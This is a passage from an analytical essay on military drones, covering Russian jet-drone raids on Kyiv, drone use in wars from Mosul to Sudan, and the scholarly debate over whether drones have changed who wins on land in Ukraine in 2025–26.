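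Still, the claim that deliveries doubled is believable, because the software should allow a larger increase. Suppose a delivery takes 40 minutes in the air and the operator must fly four of them by hand. By the fan-out formula that researchers use for robot teams, one operator could then manage ten drones. If deliveries only doubled, something other than pilots probably limited the battalion, such as the number of drones, charged batteries or people to load them. Trials with robots ran into the same limits.

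Delivering cargo also suits group control better than attacking does. The destination is known and does not move, nobody has to identify a target, and a drone that arrives late is still useful. The operator's hardest decisions come as each drone arrives, and staggering the takeoffs makes it easier to handle them one at a time.

### Mass raids and the attack on Kyiv

Russia's mass raids with Gerans, its version of the Shahed, are still salvos rather than swarms. Russia launched 77 drones on the night before 2 December 2026, 52 of them jet-powered (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*). Air force data suggested that, for the third night running, Ukraine had stopped a smaller share of the jets than of the slower drones. The jets' speed is enough to explain the difference, even if the drones don't cooperate.

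The relay modems that CEPA describes bring some raids closer to group control, but a fixed chain of relays fails if any one drone in it is lost. If the chain runs through five drones and each has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the air, the chain has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving. A mesh network is more robust because messages can take another path.

AIN and Molfar explain why Russia would want to do without the relays. To hit a moving target far behind the front, a drone needs either a link to an operator, through satellites or a relay network, or software that can find the target by itself. Otherwise it can only strike fixed coordinates. AIN and Molfar argue that even if the software is wrong a quarter of the time, large numbers of cheap drones make up for it. That may be true for an army that counts only hits, but in a salvo of 29, about seven drones would pick the wrong target,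 and over a city that is often a home.

On 2 December, after the night raid, jet drones attacked Kyiv in daylight. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія випустила по Києву 29 реактивних дронів за п'ять годин* (2026) counted 29 over five hours. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports 35 drones and ten deaths, while Zelensky said that evening that eight people had died. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the drones damaged four blocks of flats, the National Opera House, the German Embassy and 37 vehicles.

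Beskrestnov's view that these drones picked their own targets rests largely on the scatter of the hits. He said that a Shahed that loses its remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but that Russia used a different algorithm that day. Drones aimed at fixed points could also have scattered if their navigation had drifted or air defences had damaged them. Beskrestnov also had a reason to emphasise the threat, since the same statement stressed that Ukraine depends on imported missiles to shoot the drones down.

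Other evidence still makes his reading likely. AIN and Molfar report that Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones carry the small computers that navigate by camera. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes another navigation part that researchers had recently taken from a Geran, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field. These finds show that the drones could have reached Kyiv through the jamming. Evidence that they also chose what to hit would have to come from the software in the wreckage of 2 December, as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

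Kryzhanivska reports that Russia sent roughly 60 to 65 jet drones at Kyiv by day within 48 hours, although such drones do better at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia was testing its guidance on Kyiv and using residents' videos to see what the drones had hit. Daylight would help an ordinary camera, but it would also frighten more people and close more offices, so the timing doesn't prove that Russia was running a test.

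Twenty-nine drones in five hours is an average of about one every ten minutes. Even if some arrived together, most of them probably met the city's defences alone or in small groups, and no report describes them as cooperating.

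## What comparisons between wars show

In Ukraine, two armies with similar drones jam each other heavily along a slow-moving front. Most other wars are different, so comparing them with Ukraine gives a rough idea of how much the Ukrainian pattern depends on local conditions and whether drones change who wins.

### Drones in other wars

The table covers six conflicts, with Gaza and Lebanon in separate rows. It leaves out the disputed reports of a swarm over Gaza in 2021 and of autonomous drones in Libya in 2020.

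| War | What drones mainly did | Jamming and other defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul, 2016–17 | Watched Iraqi troops, guided car bombs and mortars, dropped grenades | Little jamming at first, much more within months | Iraq retook the city |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Found and struck vehicles, guns and air defences | Old Soviet missiles; effective jamming only late in the war | Azerbaijan won in 44 days |
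| Myanmar, since 2021 | Dropped bombs on army outposts | Little jamming at first; later jammers and the army's own drones | Rebels gained much ground in 2023–24 and lost some of it in 2025 |
| Gaza, from October 2023 | Hamas struck border cameras and guns; Israel searched buildings and attacked | Hamas had little to stop Israeli drones | Israel occupied much of the territory |
| Lebanon, 2023–24 | Hezbollah watched and struck Israeli positions | Heavy jamming of satellite navigation; interceptor missiles | Ceasefire after heavy Hezbollah losses |
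| Sudan, since 2023 | Both sides struck cities, depots and troops, often far from the front | Thin air defences and patchy jamming | In 2025 the army retook Khartoum and its opponents took El Fasher |
| Iran, 2026 | Iran sent one-way attack drones at Israel and Gulf states | Jets, interceptor missiles and jamming of satellite navigation | The raids did not stop American and Israeli bombing |

The battle for Mosul, the Iraqi city that Islamic State seized in 2014, most resembled the early fighting in Ukraine. The group flew shop-bought quadcopters to watch Iraqi troops, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers around roadblocks. General Raymond Thomas, then head of American special operations forces, said in 2017 that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped on a day when the group flew about 70 drones. The effect faded as Iraqi and American troops brought in jammers. Unlike Ukraine and Russia,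 Islamic State had no industry that could keep replacing its drones and redesigning their radio links.

*High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026) describes how armed groups fighting Myanmar's military government built drones with 3D printers and converted Chinese civilian models to carry mortar bombs. Those drones helped them overrun many army posts from October 2023. The army then acquired jammers and a drone fleet, and won back some towns. Both sides still have drones, but the rebels have lost the advantage of having them first.

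When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its quadcopters dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remotely controlled guns along the border. This helped blind the Israeli army for the few hours that mattered most, but it did not protect Gaza from the invasion that followed. Hezbollah's drones were more capable, and one killed four soldiers at a base in northern Israel in October 2024, but they did not prevent Israel from killing the group's leaders or invading southern Lebanon.

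Small drones mattered less in Sudan and Iran because the targets were far away. The Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, sent long-range drones against Port Sudan in 2025, hundreds of kilometres from the front. Iran's Shaheds had to cross the Gulf or several countries. Neither war provides much evidence about FPV drones or quadcopters.

In most of these wars, drones were most effective before the defender had adapted. Syria in late 2024 is a partial exception, because the government fell before it could adapt. According to early reports cited by Mandle, 150 drones and some Ukrainian operators helped the rebels of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in under two weeks. But Assad's army was weak and his allies were busy elsewhere, so the rebels might well have won without drones.

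### Three claims about a drone revolution

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article in the journal International Security by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, makes the most systematic case against a drone revolution. It builds on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that modern firepower has killed troops in the open since the First World War, so successful armies on land use cover, spread out and combine infantry with artillery. Calcara and colleagues think air war changed in a similar way from the 1960s, when better sensors and guided missiles made it extremely dangerous to fly near a capable enemy. Aircraft and air defences have since competed to find each other while staying hidden, and drones are part of the same competition.

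Enthusiasts claim that drones favour the attacker, help the weak against the strong, and make close combat unnecessary. Calcara and colleagues tested each claim against the wars in Libya (2019–20), Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Enthusiasts had cited these wars as proof, so the choice should have favoured their claims.

If drones favour the attacker, they should get past air defences without heavy losses. In Libya, the UN-recognised government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, and its opponent, Khalifa Haftar's army, lost between a third and a half of its own. The government's drones failed as long as it had no way to suppress Haftar's Russian-made Pantsir air defences. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government missile batteries and the KORAL jamming system, which jammed Haftar's radars, and the drones began to succeed. In May 2020 Haftar's crews switched off their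 radars and aimed with cameras, which KORAL could neither detect nor jam. They shot down several Turkish drones, but too late to affect the campaign.

Azerbaijan's drones had an easier time because Armenia's air defences were old and poorly connected. Azerbaijan converted Antonov An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed the radars' positions, and Azerbaijani weapons destroyed the radars. Armenia lost around sixty air-defence systems in the opening phase. Over the whole war it shot down only two of the Turkish TB2s that did much of the damage. Russian jammers later made the drones less effective, but there were too few jammers and they arrived too late.

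Calcara and colleagues looked for evidence that weaker sides turn to drones as defeat approaches, and found none. Azerbaijan and Armenia spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion a year against Armenia's $638 million. When Armenia grew desperate, it fired ballistic missiles. In Libya, Haftar's side was stronger at first and used drones more. Foreign states made, supplied and operated all the drones in that war.

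Libya is the weakest support for this part of the argument. The government began as the weaker side but broke the siege of Tripoli with the help of Turkish drones and other weapons. Calcara and colleagues reply that twelve TB2s delivered between May and July 2019 achieved little until jammers and missile batteries arrived. This is good evidence that drones were not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show that the government could have broken the siege without them, because nobody tried the jammers and missiles without drones.

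The wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya suggest that drones do not replace close combat. The battle for the hilltop city of Shusha decided the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, climbed the cliffs and fought some 2,000 Armenian troops in the streets, while fog kept the drones from helping. In Libya, the government had drones, but its force of foreign fighters still grew from about 1,000 in January 2020 to about 15,000 that summer. The claim that drones replace close combat is the easiest to refute, however, because drones could change close combat a great deal without ending it.

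### What changes when drones are cheap

Calcara and colleagues studied drones weighing more than 600 kg, whereas a Mavic weighs about one kilogram. They mention the small drones of Islamic State and the Syrian rebels only briefly, and judge that these had little effect on the fighting. A year later, four of the five researchers explicitly narrowed the claim to armed medium-altitude drones such as the Reaper and the TB2, in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023).

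Their test of losses does not carry over to small drones. The Libyan government had to stop flying after losing nearly all its 24 drones, whereas Ukraine uses up more than 200,000 a month and keeps flying. Pettyjohn calls this resilience through reconstitution, meaning that drones need not survive if an army can replace them quickly. She found that both armies preferred buying more cheap drones to protecting each one against jamming, which would have raised the price considerably. If each hit is cheap enough, a loss rate of 92 per cent could be acceptable.

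Small drones also seem to help the defender, because constant observation makes large attacks so difficult. None of the three claims predicts this. Emil Kastehelmi, a Finnish analyst whom Re: Russia cites, thinks the strip that drones control also cancels out advantages in equipment and manpower. If he is right, drones do help the weaker side when it is defending. This advantage for defenders may be the biggest change small drones have brought to land war, but a study of whether drones help attackers would not count it as a revolution.

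Pettyjohn concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield by evolution rather than revolution, mainly because small drones carry too little explosive to match an artillery barrage and because each side quickly copies the other, so neither keeps an advantage for long. Ukraine began using FPV drones as weapons, for example, and Russia was using them against the Ukrainian counteroffensive by the summer of 2023. She also acknowledged that an FPV drone reaches about six times as far as the best anti-tank weapon. Her argument about copying has held up well, but her argument about artillery has not, since drones now seem to cause around three-quarters of Russian casualties.

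Mandle, a researcher at the US Army War College, makes a stronger denial, arguing that small drones have not affected strategic outcomes, that countermeasures are eroding their advantage, and that they still depend on people. He reports that FPV drones account for only 10–15 per cent of vehicles destroyed in Ukraine, mostly after mines or missiles had stopped the vehicles. Jajcay's experience supports the claim that most had already been stopped. Watling and Reynolds give a much higher figure, 60–70 per cent, which has a broader basis.

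The War College published the essay on 31 August 2026, but Mandle mentions peace talks that analysts expected in 2025, and his latest dated examples come from December 2024. His argument is therefore of little use for judging the fighting in 2026. He also concludes that drones gave non-state groups no strategic advantage, which seems to conflict with his own account of the Houthis using drones to disrupt global shipping and make the US Navy spend costly missiles on cheap targets. Disrupting world trade from one of the poorest countries in the region looks like a strategic effect, even though the Houthis also fired missiles.

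Mandle makes an exception for fully autonomous swarms, which he expects to be revolutionary because they would overwhelm any opponent without swarms of its own. He cites no trial or battle as evidence. His doubts about today's FPV drones apply to this forecast too, because the novelty of swarms could also wear off and countermeasures could catch up with them.

### The Ukrainian front in 2026

Russia took about 1,780 square miles (4,600 square kilometres) of Ukraine in 2025, up from 1,350 square miles in 2024. Hvylya's *Russia seized 1,780 square miles in 2025 and is still losing strategically* gives these figures from the analyst Michael Kofman, who drew them from the Finnish Black Bird Group.

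The advance then slowed. The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Темпы продвижения российских войск за год упали в 16 раз* (2026) reports Institute for the Study of War figures of 481 square kilometres gained in June 2025 and 30 in June 2026, a fall from about 16 square kilometres a day to one.

Horowitz and colleagues say Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) over five days in February 2026, largely because it had scaled up its drone operations. At its average rate for 2025, Russia needed 16 days to take that much. In Horowitz and colleagues' account, Ukrainian drones hit radars and jammers first, which made it easier for other drones to reach supply routes 30 to 100 km behind the front. This resembles what Azerbaijan did with its biplanes and what Turkey did in Libya. It supports Calcara and colleagues' account of how drones succeed but casts doubt on their view of how little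 drones can achieve.

The Institute for the Study of War reached a similar view. Its analysts, quoted in Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning*, said that mid-range and front-line strikes were limiting Russia's ability to move soldiers to the front and supply them there. According to the article, the American intelligence community still believed in March 2026, a month after Ukraine's gains, that Russia had the upper hand.

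Opinions about who is winning the drone war have also changed quickly. In August 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) found that Russian drones were helping Russia advance by striking behind the Ukrainian front. That December, Kirichenko's *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (2025) gave the lead to Russia. About half a year later, his *From Moscow to Crimea, Ukraine is winning the drone war against Russia* gave it to Ukraine. Both judgments may have been right. Because both armies had huge numbers of drones throughout, the mere presence of drones can't explain why Russia gained ground in 2025 and stopped gaining it in 2026, but a change in the two sides' relative advantage might.

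*Panic in the rear* (Meduza, 2026), published in May, cautions that a tactical advantage in drones is different from a strategic breakthrough. The autumn's fighting supports that caution. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), a newsletter by the analyst Ivan Torres, puts the chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength at 80–95 per cent. In the last week of November, Russia had a net loss of ground there for the sixth week running. But the net loss was only 7.31 square kilometres, Ukraine captured nothing that week, and Russia gained about 14 square kilometres near Kharkiv. Presumably the ground Russia lost became contested and did not pass to Ukraine.

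### Other causes of the change

Several things got worse for Russia at about the same time as Ukraine's drones improved. Euromaidan Press, summarising a New York Times report, lists three in its headline: lost Starlink, throttled Telegram and missed recruits.

**Satellite links.** Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that Russia began intensifying its strikes on Ukrainian supply routes in January 2026, mainly after Russian developers started fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers. SpaceX cut off Russian access in February. A blog post by Low (2026) cites a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson as saying that Russian drone strikes behind the front near Pokrovsk then became less frequent.

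The cut-off came in the same month as the gains that Horowitz and colleagues credit to Ukrainian drones, so some of those gains may be due to a company's decision about who could use its satellites. This weakens the case that Ukraine's drone production caused the gains, but it makes drones in general look more important, because Russia lost a link that had let its own drones fly further. The cut-off must also have hurt Russian command posts that used Starlink for ordinary communications, and no published figure separates the two effects.

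An army that can't replace its losses will slow down, whatever weapons it faces. Charter97 (2026) summarises a February assessment in which Kofman thought that continued casualties at the same rate might force Russia to attack less intensely or in fewer places, though he noted that earlier predictions of Russian exhaustion had proved wrong. Recruitment and drones are hard to treat as rival explanations, because drones cause most of the casualties that recruits must replace. Poor recruitment would be an independent cause only to the extent that fewer men volunteered for reasons unrelated to drones, such as smaller bonuses or better jobs elsewhere.

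Ukraine's manpower also matters. An analyst interviewed in *The main danger not the Russian advance but the air terror* says that the Ukrainian front-line force was slowly losing effectiveness in 2025 and has since stabilised. A few more infantrymen in the right places could have slowed Russian infiltration even without additional drones.

**Longer-range strikes.** The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* from the end of May finds that Ukrainian mid-range strikes were disrupting Russian logistics. Most of the weapons that Horowitz and colleagues discuss here are drones, so longer-range strikes are an alternative explanation to FPV drones and quadcopters, but not to drones in general. In June Re: Russia warned that a Ukrainian "logistical lockdown", together with poor Russian recruitment, could cause parts of the Russian front to collapse within three to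 six months. The forecast assumed that Russia would not adapt and that Ukraine would get many more drones. Six months later the front has not collapsed, and Russia is still taking small areas.

*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russian military bloggers were acknowledging Ukrainian counterattacks near Lyman and criticising lies within the army. If officers report holding villages they don't hold, their headquarters will send reinforcements and shells to the wrong places. Russia's restrictions on Telegram, the messaging app that many of its units used, would have made such errors harder to correct. These command failures help the attacker, with or without drones.

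Ukraine also needed infantry to retake ground. Horowitz and colleagues note, as Watling did, that Ukrainian troops try to move when Russian drone surveillance is weakest. In Kofman's account of the successful counterattack near Kupiansk in autumn 2025, drones isolated an area and weakened the Russians in it, and infantry then advanced gradually. Both accounts fit Biddle's theory, since the attackers hid, dispersed and used infantry together with other weapons.

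Drones probably contributed a great deal to the change in 2026, because they are involved in most of the other causes as well, but there is much less evidence that they were enough to cause it on their own. The analyst in *The main danger* says Ukraine extended its drone coverage over Russian forces in some places but not along the whole front. Torres divides the front into 18 strips and records ground gained, attacks and the balance of forces in each. Researchers could add weekly counts of drone strikes and compare the periods before and after the Starlink cut-off to see whether Russia slowed most where Ukraine's drone advantage grew most. They would have to allow for commanders sending drones to the places under most pressure, which would make drones look ineffective there.

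### What a handful of wars cannot settle

Part of the disagreement over whether drones are a revolution is about what should count as one. Horowitz and colleagues, who are among the most favourable to drones, say that Ukraine's progress may not make a settlement any more likely. Mandle could accept that and still deny that drones have had a strategic effect. But if Ukraine would have lost without drones, they have already had an enormous strategic effect by preventing a defeat. Whether it would have lost is uncertain, because without drones Ukraine might have received more shells, mobilised more men or accepted terms.

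Comparisons between wars can't isolate the effect of drones, because the wars differ in too many other ways. Azerbaijan had more drones than Armenia, but it also had more money, Turkish help and favourable ground. Analysts also tend to choose wars in which drones attracted attention, which leaves out wars in which one side bought drones and they had little effect. Comparisons within a war, such as the Libyan government's results before and after Turkey sent jammers, are more convincing because most other conditions stayed the same.

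The static front in Ukraine limits the lessons further. Crews there can learn the ground, set up relays and repair workshops, and receive thousands of drones at known places. Reconnaissance crews, with their heavy equipment, would have more trouble keeping up with an army that moved 30 km a day. The Syrian rebels advanced quickly with drones in 2024, but the army they faced barely resisted. A fast war between two capable armies with plenty of small drones has not yet happened.

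The Black Sea campaign is a better guide to a war over Taiwan than the trench fighting in Ukraine. Ukraine had almost no navy, yet its crewless boats, together with coastal missiles, made Sevastopol too dangerous for much of the Russian fleet. Horowitz and colleagues report that a crewless boat used air-to-air missiles to shoot down a Russian fighter in 2025. They also credit a drone boat with sinking the cruiser Moskva, but Ukrainian missiles sank it. Even without the Moskva, the campaign is the strongest example of drones helping a much weaker side, an effect that Calcara and colleagues did not find on land.

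Like Ukraine, Taiwan would be defending a coast against a larger navy. But Turkey closed the Bosphorus to Russian warships in 2022, so Russia couldn't bring in more ships to replace its losses. China has the world's largest shipbuilding industry, and no third country could keep its reinforcements away by closing a strait.
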